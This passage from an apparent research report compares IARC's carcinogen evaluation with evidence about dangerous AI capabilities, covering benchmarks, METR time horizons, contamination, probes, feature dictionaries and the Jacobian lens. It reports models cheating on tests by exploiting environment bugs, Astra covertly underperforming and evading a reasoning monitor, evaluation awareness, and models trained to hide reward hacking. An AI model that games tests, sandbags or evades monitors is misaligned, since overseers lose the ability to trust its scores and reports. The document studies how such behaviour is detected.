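Williamson finds two principles behind IARC's methods. Evidential Proximity means that, other things being equal, a study counts for more when the mechanisms in its subjects are more similar to those in the population in question. IARC therefore gives more weight to findings from exposed people than from mice. Independence means that a panel judges each agent only on evidence about that agent. IARC already makes one exception, for agents that belong to a class that includes known or probable carcinogens.

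Both principles are sensible, but they caused trouble in the 2018 evaluation of styrene. The preliminary verdicts ranked styrene (2A) above styrene-7,8-oxide (2B), even though the mechanistic subgroup had ruled out the main alternative to styrene acting only through the oxide.

If styrene acts only through the oxide, any evidence that styrene causes cancer is also evidence that the oxide does. The contradiction would therefore remain even if IARC replied that its groups are not probabilities and only rank the strength of the evidence. This argument assumes that the oxide acts the same way whether the body makes it or a person breathes it in.

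The panel could reach its final verdicts only because it had separate mechanistic evidence about the oxide. Under Independence, the panel could not use the verdict on styrene to raise the verdict on the oxide. The finding about how the body converts styrene did not help either, because it did not concern any of the ten key characteristics. It also came largely from the kind of laboratory work that Evidential Proximity ranks low, although such work may be the best way to find out what the body does with a chemical.

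Williamson proposes a general exception to Independence that would let a panel consider verdicts on other agents whenever the mechanistic evidence about the agent under review gives it good reason to. Laboratory evidence could be enough to justify this. He considered a narrower rule, that no agent should rank above the substance through which it acts, but the verdict on that substance might be old and based on less evidence, and some agents cause cancer by more than one route.

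His exception would handle the styrene case, but it relies heavily on a panel's judgement of what counts as a good reason. Jones and colleagues discuss a related criticism of Evidential Pluralism, that simple rules are harder to manipulate than flexible standards. A panel could reduce the risk of manipulation by writing down the pathway it relies on and the evidence for each step.

### Key characteristics as hypotheses

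*The evidential role of the key characteristics of carcinogens* (Wilde and Williamson, 2024) argues that panels should treat each key characteristic as a rough hypothesis about a mechanism. "Is genotoxic" would then stand for the hypothesis that the agent damages DNA and that this damage leads to cancer.

IARC's rules distinguish key characteristics from hypothesized pathways, partly because a panel that starts with a detailed pathway may overlook evidence that does not fit. Wilde and Williamson answer that a hypothesis need not be detailed, and that the list of ten key characteristics already directs panels towards some evidence and away from the rest.

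The main benefit of their proposal is that it makes the second link, from a key characteristic to cancer, explicit. They accept that many harmless agents have key characteristics and that this link is often the uncertain one. They suggest that mechanistic evidence is coherent enough to count as strong if the panel has strong evidence for every link in one chain, or strong evidence that the agent starts so many chains that at least one probably leads to cancer.

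The link from PFOA's two key characteristics to cancer was the weak one, so PFOA would fail the first test. It might pass the second, but only if two uncertain chains are enough, and Wilde and Williamson do not say how many a panel needs.

### What a capability verdict claims

To say that an agent causes cancer in humans means that more people in a population get cancer with the exposure than would have without it. One cancer in an exposed person shows very little, because people also get cancer without the exposure. Researchers therefore have to compare groups, and confounding can bias those comparisons.

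By contrast, "this model can do *T*" means that at least one feasible form of elicitation gets the model to do *T*. Evaluators have to decide what counts as feasible, such as anything a skilled team could try in a month, but then a single success can be enough. For example, models do not break into well-defended networks by accident, so evaluators who see one do it don't need a comparison group.

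For a success to count, the model must have done the difficult steps itself, on a task that tests *T*, and luck must be an unlikely explanation. One correct answer to a question with four options shows little, because a guess would be right a quarter of the time. A threshold may also require reliability, such as success in half of all attempts, in which case evaluators need a success rate.

Failed attempts to elicit a capability can't by themselves refute the claim that a model has it, however many there are, because another form of elicitation might still work. IARC has a similar problem when it tries to show that an agent is harmless.

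The Russo–Williamson thesis therefore does not apply to AI models unchanged. After a sound success, evaluators know that the model can do *T*, even if they don't know how. Mechanisms become relevant if evaluators doubt that the success was sound, for instance because the model may have recited a published solution. Internal evidence might then help to show whether it was sound, much as mechanistic evidence can help to distinguish causation from confounding.

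Internal evidence could add even more when every attempt to elicit a capability has failed, because evaluators then have to judge whether untried methods would work. Signs that the model is deliberately underperforming would suggest that another method might succeed, though the model might still fail if it tried.

It would be harder to use internal evidence to show that a model *cannot* do something. Evaluators might find that the model lacks one mechanism for the task, but it could have another they have not discovered, just as the heart drugs had an effect that was not suspected. IARC could set aside the kidney tumours caused by *d*-limonene because it knew that people lack a protein the mechanism depends on. Evaluators would need similar knowledge of every way a model might do the task.

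Mechanistic evidence about cancer is most useful when studies in humans have found a link but cannot rule out confounding, or when the only good cancer studies are in animals. Evidence from inside an AI model is likely to be most useful when the model has failed all the behavioural tests and evaluators need to know whether it really lacks the capability.

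## Behavioural evidence of AI capabilities and how it comes out weak or conflicting

In 2026, behavioural tests often left room for doubt, even for the most closely studied models. Some results were too imprecise to interpret, and others depended on how the evaluators scored them.

### Five kinds of evidence

Developers and outside evaluators mostly rely on five kinds of behavioural evidence.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
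|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks: fixed sets of tasks, usually with automatic scoring | How models compare on the same tasks | Whether the model had seen the answers, and whether the skill carries over to real work |
| Simulated tasks, such as an attack on a mock company network | Whether the model can complete a long chain of steps | How it would do against a real target with people defending it |
| Expert testing, in which specialists set the model a real problem | Whether the model can do the dangerous thing, or something very close to it | How often it would succeed, and whether a failure reflects the model or the test |
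| Randomised trials, in which only some participants have the model's help | Whether the model makes people more successful | Small effects, and the effects of newer models |
| Incidents outside a test | That a model did something under real conditions | How hard the task was, and what other models could do |

In July 2026, for example, models in an OpenAI hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) mainly discusses the safety lessons, but the incident is also evidence of capability against a real target. It is still hard to compare with a capability threshold, because Hugging Face may be easier or harder to attack than a bank or a power grid.

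### One model with three time horizons

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures a model's "time horizon". This is the length of task that the model completes half the time, where length means how long a skilled person would need. In June 2026 METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and detected more cheating than with any other public model it had tested using the same tools. The model exploited bugs in the test environment or used methods that the task did not allow. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated the time horizon in three ways:

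| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The results differ so much partly because the test has few long tasks. Only five of its 228 tasks would take a person 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. When METR left out the cheating attempts, it had no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

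Each method also assumes something about how the model would have done without the shortcut. Counting cheating as failure assumes the model could not have solved the task honestly, and counting cheating as success assumes it could have. Leaving out attempts that involved cheating assumes those tasks were no harder for the model than others of similar length, which is doubtful because a model may be more likely to cheat when it is stuck.

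METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It still concluded that the model did not reach the "Critical" level for AI self-improvement, the higher of two danger levels in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. It relied on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This resembles how IARC can judge a chemical by its class. The conclusion is reasonable, but a trend in earlier models is poor evidence about whether a new model has departed from it. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication, although METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

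### Results from small samples

In February 2026 Hong and colleagues reported a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted a series of biology laboratory tasks, some with help from AI models and some without. The main endpoint was completing the whole series, which 5.2% of those with AI help did, compared with 6.6% of those without. A statistical model of the separate tasks instead gave an estimated 1.4-fold increase in success from AI help. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data were compatible with anything from AI making people about a quarter less successful to AI more than doubling their success.

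These two findings hardly conflict, because neither is precise. If the groups were about equal in size, the percentages correspond to four people in one group and five in the other. Even if ten people had finished with AI help and five without it, the difference would not have been statistically significant. The trial is far too imprecise to meet a standard like IARC's for "evidence suggesting lack of carcinogenicity". It also used models from mid-2025, so it provides little evidence about the models that developers were assessing a year later.

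The UK government's AI Security Institute recorded three complete break-ins in ten runs of a simulated network attack in April 2026, and six in ten runs in May. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large more than a third of the time. The improvement may be real if the model or its tools changed between the two tests, but ten runs per test are too few to show it.

Both results show that a model can complete the attack. But if a threshold requires success in at least half of all attempts, the April result falls below it and the May result above it. In either month, the true success rate could be above or below the threshold.

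### Weak elicitation, refusals and memorised answers

Outside evaluators often have too little time or access to get a model's best performance. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, note that the evaluators UK AISI and Apollo Research each had less than a week with one of Anthropic's Claude models. They argue that more access would reduce missed capabilities and false alarms, since evaluators could debug their tests and rerun those that gave surprising results.

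The time allowed for testing matters more as tasks get longer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for the company's most capable model at its release in September, describes a test in which Astra had to find and exploit unknown flaws in a web browser. Astra broke a version that lacked some of the usual protections after 29 hours, and the official release after another 12. Apollo had three days to run different tests on Astra, and a single attempt as long as this one would have taken more than half of that time.

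Refusals can also hide a capability. OpenAI trains its models to decline many biology questions, so a low score may reflect refusals rather than inability. OpenAI therefore also reports an upper bound that counts every refusal as correct. The table gives both scores for Astra on four tests of practical laboratory knowledge, with the indicative thresholds that OpenAI based on experts' performance.

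| Test | Threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Troubleshooting published protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

The tacit knowledge test is the only one where the treatment of refusals moves Astra's score across the threshold. It has 60 questions, so the scores correspond to 38 correct answers, 16 refusals and 6 errors. SecureBio, a non-profit that also tested Astra, instead leaves refusals out of its own scores. By that method Astra would score 38 out of 44, or 86%. This is still above the threshold, so the raw score is the misleading one.

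Contamination has the opposite effect and makes a model look more capable than it is. A benchmark is contaminated if its answers, or material close to them, were in the model's training data. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which asks a model to turn 41 known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. On one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different published flaw and used that instead. OpenAI then built a new version from 20 flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two previously unreported flaws. OpenAI could settle much of the doubt about Astra's score with a better behavioural test, without looking inside the model.

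Evidence that a model used a shortcut does not show that it needed one. Anthropic corrected Claude Sonnet 4.6's score on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, after identifying 11 answers that the model had reached in unintended ways. When Anthropic removed the leaked material and reran those questions, the model still got five of them right.

### Evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance

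Apollo found references to being under evaluation in Astra's written reasoning in 41% of samples at one high reasoning setting and 51% at the highest. Apollo's tests were about deception and sabotage, but models also reason about the test when evaluators are measuring ability. For example, METR observed substantial reasoning about the evaluation environment in GPT-5.6 Sol.

On some especially hard hacking tasks, much of Astra's reasoning of this kind was about whether the tasks were deliberately impossible. A model that wrongly concludes that they are might stop trying, so its score would understate its ability. But a model that thinks about how the scorer works might find a way to exploit it and raise its score. Evaluators who know only that a model has noticed a test therefore can't tell which way to adjust the result.

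Research on a smaller model suggests that refusal rates depend on what kind of test the model's reasoning identifies. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (Zhuang and Aranguri, 2026) sampled 500 responses from Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, to each of 55 harmful requests. The model refused 35% of the time when its reasoning did not mention a test, 43% when its reasoning described the request as a test of its abilities, and 80% when it described the request as a test of its safety limits. A developer that reports only the overall rate of evaluation awareness would miss this difference.

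The comparison does not establish that the beliefs caused the refusals, since some requests may have prompted both. Zhuang and Aranguri also inserted sentences about testing into the model's reasoning and found that this changed its behaviour. However, they report opposite directions for the effect in their results and discussion sections, so it is hard to draw a conclusion from it. They studied harmful requests rather than difficult tasks, and a model that becomes more willing to answer does not necessarily perform at its best.

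Deliberate underperformance is a more serious problem, because it can make a dangerous model look safe. OpenAI tested whether Astra could underperform without getting caught. It asked the model to do badly on 400 multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge, and accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. A second AI model checked Astra's written reasoning for signs of underperformance. When OpenAI also told Astra to avoid detection, this monitor caught fewer than 11% of the questions on which Astra had underperformed, compared with nearly all for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a similar test with software tasks, the monitor caught none of Astra's underperformance.

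OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch Astra if the model tried to underperform covertly. The experiment shows what Astra can do when asked, so it is not evidence that Astra underperforms on its own initiative. But it greatly weakens the common reassurance that a model hiding its abilities would reveal this in its written reasoning.

Models' written reasoning may also become less informative as they improve. UK AISI measured how hard a mathematics problem Astra can solve without writing any reasoning. Astra's time horizon was 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol, though the institute warned that contamination might have inflated the result.

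Astra's low score on a protein-binding test illustrates the difficulty. The model had to pick out the one protein of five that binds to a target, without knowing that there was only one. Astra scored 0%, while the generally weaker GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.6%. Always picking one protein at random would score about 20%. A version of Astra trained not to refuse also scored zero, so refusals are an unlikely explanation. Astra may have been unable to do the task, or may have had a habit of naming several proteins or none. The score alone cannot rule out deliberate underperformance either. OpenAI has retired the test, mainly because a variable name gave away the number of correct answers to some earlier versions of the model, but does not explain the zero.

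### How developers reach a verdict

A model meets OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of all severity levels in many hardened (strongly protected) real-world critical systems without human help. It also meets the threshold if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) cites expert assessments and strong results in preliminary evaluations. The company immediately paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. Acting before it had a firm verdict was sensible, because waiting for one might have left a dangerous model without proper safeguards.

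On 1 September OpenAI designated Astra Critical, its first model at that level, citing benchmarks and the experts' tests on hardened software. Besides breaking the browser, Astra had found several unknown flaws in an operating system and used them to gain full control from an ordinary user account.

The evidence was mixed. Irregular, an AI security company, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. OpenAI's card reports these results alongside those of its own experts without reconciling them. The two sets of evaluators may have meant different things by "hardened", or Irregular may have elicited less of the model's capability.

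OpenAI was right to give more weight to the successes when judging whether a model can do something. The successes were on real software, and OpenAI's experts were not allowed to give the model any ideas. The word "many" in the first condition has weaker support, because the experts' main evidence came from one browser and one operating system. Some further support comes from Irregular's findings, which include previously unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases.

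The evidence is weaker for the verdicts that Astra fell below a threshold. OpenAI treated Astra as High in biology as a precaution, because the model exceeded three of the four thresholds for laboratory knowledge. It decided that Astra was not Critical in biology because the model fell short on four other tests, in which it had to predict things such as how changing a protein affects the protein's function. OpenAI calls the thresholds for these tests preliminary and accepts that the tasks are stand-ins for the real danger. Failing them is therefore only weak evidence that a model cannot design a new pathogen.

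In September 2026, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5.5 reached the lower of its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1, but not the higher one, CB-2. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a summary by a site that tracks companies' policies, a model reaches CB-2 if it could replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. An earlier version of the threshold referred to helping expert-backed teams with moderate resources. Anthropic describes the change as a clarification, but the new threshold seems harder to meet, so the same test results might lead to a different verdict under each version.

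Developers also judge new models by comparing them with older ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 concludes that the model does not advance the frontier beyond the company's most capable model. In July, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5 did not cross its threshold for automating AI research, noting that the model's abilities in this area were comparable to those of Claude Mythos 5. Such comparisons save a great deal of testing, but if an evaluator missed a capability in the older model, the verdict on the newer one may be wrong for the same reason.

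### Where internal evidence enters the assessment

OpenAI's capability assessment of Astra cites no interpretability findings. It mentions using "probes" to identify refusals when adjusting the biology scores, but does not specify whether these read the model's activations. Even if they do, they only help score a behavioural test. OpenAI also uses classifiers that read activations to detect people misusing its models for cyberattacks, but these are safeguards and had no stated role in the Critical designation.

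The alignment sections, which assess whether Astra tends to act as its developer intends, also rely on the model's actions and written reasoning. That reasoning has become less revealing, so OpenAI is investigating methods that monitor activations instead.

Other work uses internal evidence mainly to assess how a model is inclined to behave. Zhuang and Aranguri cite Anthropic's system cards for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 as examples of safety evaluations in which researchers alter activations to suppress evaluation awareness. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, advise companies to report a model's "means", "motive" and "opportunity" to cause harm. They list capability benchmarks under means and interpretability results under motive.

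Outside evaluators usually have to rely on behavioural evidence, because developers let them query a model but not inspect its activations. Charnock and colleagues recommend fuller access when a model may represent a large jump in capability or when the decision to release it depends on the evaluation.

Delaney and colleagues' division between means and motive makes sense if a test of means gives the same result whatever the motive. Deliberate underperformance breaks that assumption, because a model inclined to hide an ability would score lower on a benchmark. Evaluators who consider internal evidence only when assessing motive could then miss the reason to distrust that score.

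## Evidence from reading a model's internal states

When a model scores suspiciously low on a test, evaluators with access to its activations can check them for signs that it recognised the test or held back. Observational methods do this without altering the model. They need few resources and can detect things that the model never writes, but their results are easy to overinterpret.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

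Suppose a researcher finds that a model's activations differ between computer code with a security flaw and sound code. Someone might take this as support for any of three claims:

- Information about the flaw is present in the activations.
- The model uses this information when it writes its answer.
- The model can break into a company network with it.

The easiest thing to establish is that information is present in a model's activations. But a probe may recover information that the model encodes without using, as *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., Anthropic, July 2026) points out. To show that the model uses the information, researchers normally have to change the activations and see whether the output changes. Even a model that uses information about a security flaw may be unable to turn the flaw into a working attack, or to get from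 the first machine to the next.

### How a probe works

A language model works in successive layers, and each layer produces a list of activations, *h*, for every word or part of a word. A probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant:

score = *w*·*h* + *b*

The weights *w* and the constant *b* belong to the probe and are separate from the model's own weights. Researchers often find *w* by subtracting the average activations on one kind of prompt from the average on another. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) used this method to look for signs that a model can tell tests from ordinary use. It produced one probe per layer for each of six sets of training prompts, for a total of 480 probes in an 80-layer model.

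In a model with only two activations, the activations might average (3, 1) on prompts from tests and (1, 2) on ordinary prompts. Then *w* is the difference, (2, −1), and setting *b* to −2.5 puts a score of zero halfway between the two averages. A new prompt with activations (2.5, 1) scores 2 × 2.5 − 1 × 1 − 2.5 = 1.5, which is on the test side.

The researchers then try the probe on ten more prompts of each kind and choose a cut-off:

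| Cut-off | Hits (tests flagged) | False alarms (ordinary prompts flagged) | Hit rate minus false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 0.7 |

*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) uses the cut-off that maximizes the difference in the last column. Here that cut-off is 1, and it makes a flag eight times as common on tests as on ordinary prompts, a likelihood ratio of 8. Researchers also report the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen test scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary prompt. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

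Real models have thousands of activations per layer, so a probe has thousands of weights to adjust and can fit meaningless patterns. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a check called a control task. They gave each word an arbitrary label and trained a second probe to predict it. If the second probe does nearly as well as the original, the original probe's accuracy may come from memorising examples. As a related check, the 2025 study compared its 480 probes with random directions and with simple rules based on features such as prompt length.

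### When a probe detects the wrong property

A probe can pass these checks by detecting a real feature that only correlates with the property of interest. For example, most test prompts look like exam questions and most ordinary prompts look like chat, so a probe trained to tell them apart may learn only the difference in format.

Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, separated the effect of a prompt's layout from that of its purpose in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model. She trained a standard probe on benchmark questions and ordinary user requests of similar length. To get prompts whose layout didn't match their purpose, she had another model rewrite user requests as benchmark-style questions, and took opening lines from a dialogue test as examples of tests that look like chat. She then trained a second probe on all four kinds of prompt.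 The table shows how often each probe classed a prompt as a test.

| Prompts | Standard probe | Probe trained on all four kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Test dialogues that look like chat | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Ordinary user requests | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| User requests rewritten as benchmark questions | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe was almost perfect on the kinds of prompts it was trained on. When the layout changed, it raised false alarms on nearly every rewritten request and missed every chat-like test. Rewriting requests in an academic tone without changing the layout made almost no difference, so the probe was responding to layout rather than style.

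The second probe did much better, but its test prompts came from the same four collections as its training prompts, so it may have learned to recognise the collections. Neither probe flagged any of 920 prompts from two well-known safety benchmarks, which suggests the improvement does not generalise far. The later *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) includes controls for surface cues because of findings like these.

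The same method can also work on one model and fail on another. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) built probes for six models from 16 pairs of prompts, with each pair framing the same task once as a test and once as ordinary use. In five models the probes worked best in the middle or later layers. In the sixth, Nemotron3-49B, a probe reading the last word of the prompt worked only in the first few layers and was close to chance in the rest. An evaluator who had checked the method on the other five could easily have concluded that Nemotron3-49B does not recognise tests.

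### Feature dictionaries

To train a probe, researchers must decide what to look for and collect labelled examples. A feature dictionary can turn up concepts that nobody chose in advance. Researchers usually make one with a sparse autoencoder, a small second network that they train on the activations of the model they are studying.

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, describe the method. The autoencoder converts a list of *N* activations into a longer list of *M* features, most of them zero for any given input, and rebuilds the original activations from the few that remain:

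*h* ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*ₘ*d*ₘ

Each *d* is a fixed direction the autoencoder has learned, and each *f* is the strength of the corresponding feature on this input. A layer with 4,000 activations might have a dictionary of 50,000 features, of which 60 are active on a particular word. The autoencoder is trained to rebuild the activations accurately from few features at a time.

The features come without names, so a researcher or another language model reads the passages where a feature is most active and writes a label, such as "security flaws in code". They can test the label by using it to predict where the feature will be active in new text.

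A convincing label for a feature may reveal little about what the model has learned. In 2025 Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on networks with random weights and got features whose labels scored about as well as those from trained networks, probably because even a random network preserves some of the patterns in its input text. A claim that a model has learned a concept should therefore include evidence that the feature is missing from a random network of the same design.

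Labels can also fail on new kinds of text. Lee and colleagues cite a case in which researchers used chat data to identify a feature for refusing requests, but the feature did not carry over to ordinary web text. They also imagine a translation model trained on data in which all the doctors are men and all the men are doctors. A neuron that responds to those doctors could represent "doctor" or "male", and no example from that data can show which. Autoencoders trained from different random starting points may also not find the same features, which Barez and colleagues list among the method's known failures.

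Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested whether the dictionaries learned by sparse autoencoders help detect harmful intent in users' requests. In March 2025 it reported that simple probes did better than methods based on these dictionaries, including on kinds of request that were not in the training data, and that it would give research on sparse autoencoders lower priority. The task favoured probes because the team knew what it was looking for and had labelled examples. Dictionaries may still be useful for suggesting what to look for, but an evaluator testing for one particular property should start with a probe.

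### Reading words from the activations

Gurnee and colleagues introduced the Jacobian lens, which translates a model's activations into words. For each layer, they measured how small changes in the activations alter the model's final layer, then averaged the effect over a thousand texts to get a matrix *J*. Multiplying the activations *h* by *J* estimates their usual effect on the final layer, and the model's output step converts that estimate into a score for every word in its vocabulary. The highest-scoring words are those that the activations generally make the model more likely to write, now or later.

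In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was asked to copy a sentence about a painting while working out 3² − 2 in its head. When the model was partway through writing "crookedly", the lens showed "arithmetic", then "nine" and then "seven" in successive layers, though the model wrote none of these words. In other examples, the lens detected a bug in some code and the biological function of a protein from its raw sequence.

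*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, includes a partial replication by Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind. Nanda reproduced the core claims on the open-weight model Qwen 3.6 27B. He expects the lens to be useful for generating hypotheses about odd behaviour, but doubts that all the finer details hold for other models.

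The lens has entries only for single vocabulary items, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words, and an idea without a short name may not appear at all. Its output is mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026) shows that the method also favours certain directions for mathematical reasons, so a concept's prominence in the lens may not reflect its importance to the task.

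A model can use information that the lens does not show. For example, models track how many characters are in a line of text because this helps them predict where the line will break. The count influences the output, but it appears in the lens only when the task explicitly calls for it. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the lens could miss a well-practised form of misbehaviour in the same way. It could also miss a well-practised dangerous skill, so evaluators should not lower a verdict because the lens shows nothing.

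The table summarises what a positive finding from each method can support.

| Method | The information is present | The model uses it | The model can do the dangerous task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Yes, if controls rule out layout and similar cues | No | No |
| Feature dictionary | Yes, if the label holds on new data and a random network lacks the feature | No | No |
| Jacobian lens | Yes, for concepts with a short name | Suggestive, because the words reflect usual effects on output | No |

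### Recognising a test without mentioning it

Developers usually measure evaluation awareness by searching a model's written reasoning for mentions of a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites figures that show why this is unreliable. When the UK AI Security Institute asked two Claude models after each interaction whether it had been a test, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of the tests and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. But unprompted mentions of a test fell from 11.0% for Opus 4.5 to 2.3% for Opus 4.6. A developer that counted only these mentions would have concluded that the newer model was less aware of tests.

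Gurnee and colleagues tried to measure this awareness with the lens. They scored how strongly the activations pointed towards "fictional" and "simulation", relative to a hundred unrelated words. They then compared the scores with another method, which turns activations into short descriptions that a language model grades. That method had flagged 198 of about 94,000 positions in test transcripts of Opus 4.6. The lens scores distinguished the flagged positions from a sample of the others with an AUC of 0.853.

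In a separate check, Gurnee and colleagues rewrote the prompts of eleven test suites to look more like real use. The average score fell on all eleven, as it should, and the drop was significant on eight. But only ten of sixteen evaluations scored higher than ordinary conversations with Claude.

The AUC shows that two ways of reading activations tend to agree. Both could still be wrong, for instance if both respond to fiction as a topic. To find out, researchers need to know whether the model took each prompt for a test. They can't infer this from the prompt's source, since a model may treat a benchmark question as an ordinary request.

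Donnelly and colleagues got such labels by training the open-weight model Qwen3.5-27B to put a particular symbol in its answer whenever it recognises a test, and not to mention the test in its written reasoning. They then tested whether three kinds of method could predict from the activations whether the symbol would appear, without information about what the symbol meant. The methods were ten probes, 22 ways of scoring the Jacobian lens, and a copy of the model trained to answer questions about activations. None was reliable, and they did not consistently beat guessing.

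This is the best test of these methods so far, and its result is discouraging because the model relied on obvious cues. The result is still open to some doubt, because the symbol is a good but imperfect stand-in for recognising a test, and because the researchers built all the methods on the original model, whose activations may have changed with further training. A developer could build a probe on the exact model under test, but it would lack the labels that made this experiment possible, so it could not tell whether the probe worked.

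### Deception, unstated knowledge and deliberate underperformance

Probes that detect deception have produced some of the best published results. In 2025 Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with simple examples of honest and dishonest answers, then tested them on more realistic cases, such as concealing insider trading. The AUC was between 0.96 and 0.999. With a cut-off that flagged 1% of ordinary chats, their probe caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive answers. They still did not consider it good enough to be a robust defence.

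The false-alarm rate matters more when what a probe detects is rare. Suppose an evaluator applies a probe with a 95% hit rate and a 1% false-alarm rate to 94,000 positions, of which 198 are genuine cases. The probe would correctly flag about 188 positions and falsely flag about 938, so only about one flag in six would be correct.

The clearest evidence that a model can hold knowledge it does not state comes from questions about ordinary facts. Zorik Gekhman and colleagues (2025) put such questions to three open-weight models and compared two ways of ranking candidate answers, one using the model's outputs and the other using a probe on its activations. The probe ranked correct answers above wrong ones more often, by an average relative margin of 40%. On some questions it ranked the answers perfectly even though the model never produced the right one in a thousand attempts.

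That result is a reason not to treat repeated failure as proof that a model lacks knowledge. It does not show that the model could have used the hidden fact, because recognising a correct answer is easier than producing one, and designing an attack or an experiment takes many correct answers in a row. An evaluator who found such hidden knowledge would have good reason to try other forms of elicitation, but not yet to declare the threshold crossed.

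A probe that detects deliberate underperformance would be the most useful kind for capability verdicts. The Apollo probes did well on one set of examples in which the model underperformed on purpose. In a harder trial later in 2025, the UK AI Security Institute had one team prepare several models, some of which underperformed deliberately. A second team tried to identify which ones did, but could not do so reliably. Methods that read the models' internals looked more promising than behavioural ones, but they were not dependable either. Evaluators cannot yet assume that a probe that works on known examples of underperformance will detect it in a new model.

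### The search for a signature of a dangerous capability

The AI counterpart of a key characteristic would be an internal signature that appears in models with a given dangerous capability and is absent from similar models without it. Searches found no study showing such a signature for any dangerous capability, but they could have missed developers' unpublished work.

Some findings on other properties come closer. Gurnee and colleagues applied the lens to a model that other researchers had trained to exploit the biases of an automated grader and to hide this from users. The words "reward" and "bias" were among the lens's top 25 words at the start of the model's responses, even to questions such as "What is 17 times 23?" Neither word ever reached the top 25 in a version without the hidden goal. This comparison has the control group that IARC's list lacked, but it covers only one model of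 each kind and concerns a goal rather than an ability.

They also compared four stages of a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. On 40 ordinary coding prompts, words such as "fake", "secretly" and "fraud" appeared in the three later stages and almost never in a clean baseline. The first of these later stages had been trained on documents describing how to cheat, but had not yet gone through the training that taught it to cheat. The words may therefore reflect the content of a model's training documents as well as its behavior. A signature for hacking skill could have the same weakness, since any model trained on enough text about computer security might show it.

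Evaluation awareness has the most evidence across models. According to Devbunova, a 2025 scaling study found that the probe signal for evaluation awareness rises regularly with model size, from 270 million to 70 billion parameters. But the study's probes could have learned to distinguish exam layouts from chat, and larger models may simply separate the two more cleanly. A supposed signature of a dangerous capability could likewise just reflect model size.

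Probes also don't transfer between models, because each model arranges its activations differently. Researchers have to train a new probe for each model, and for that they need examples of the model using the capability. Evaluators have no such examples when the model has failed every test, which is when they would most like to use a probe.

Researchers might get around this in two ways. First, they could align the activations of different models. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) reports that language and vision models agree approximately once researchers rotate one set of lens directions to match the other. If that also holds between language models, researchers could apply a signature found in one model to another, but they would still have to show that it marks a capability and not just a shared topic. Second, they could compare the words that the lens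 produces, which requires no alignment but only works for ideas with short names.

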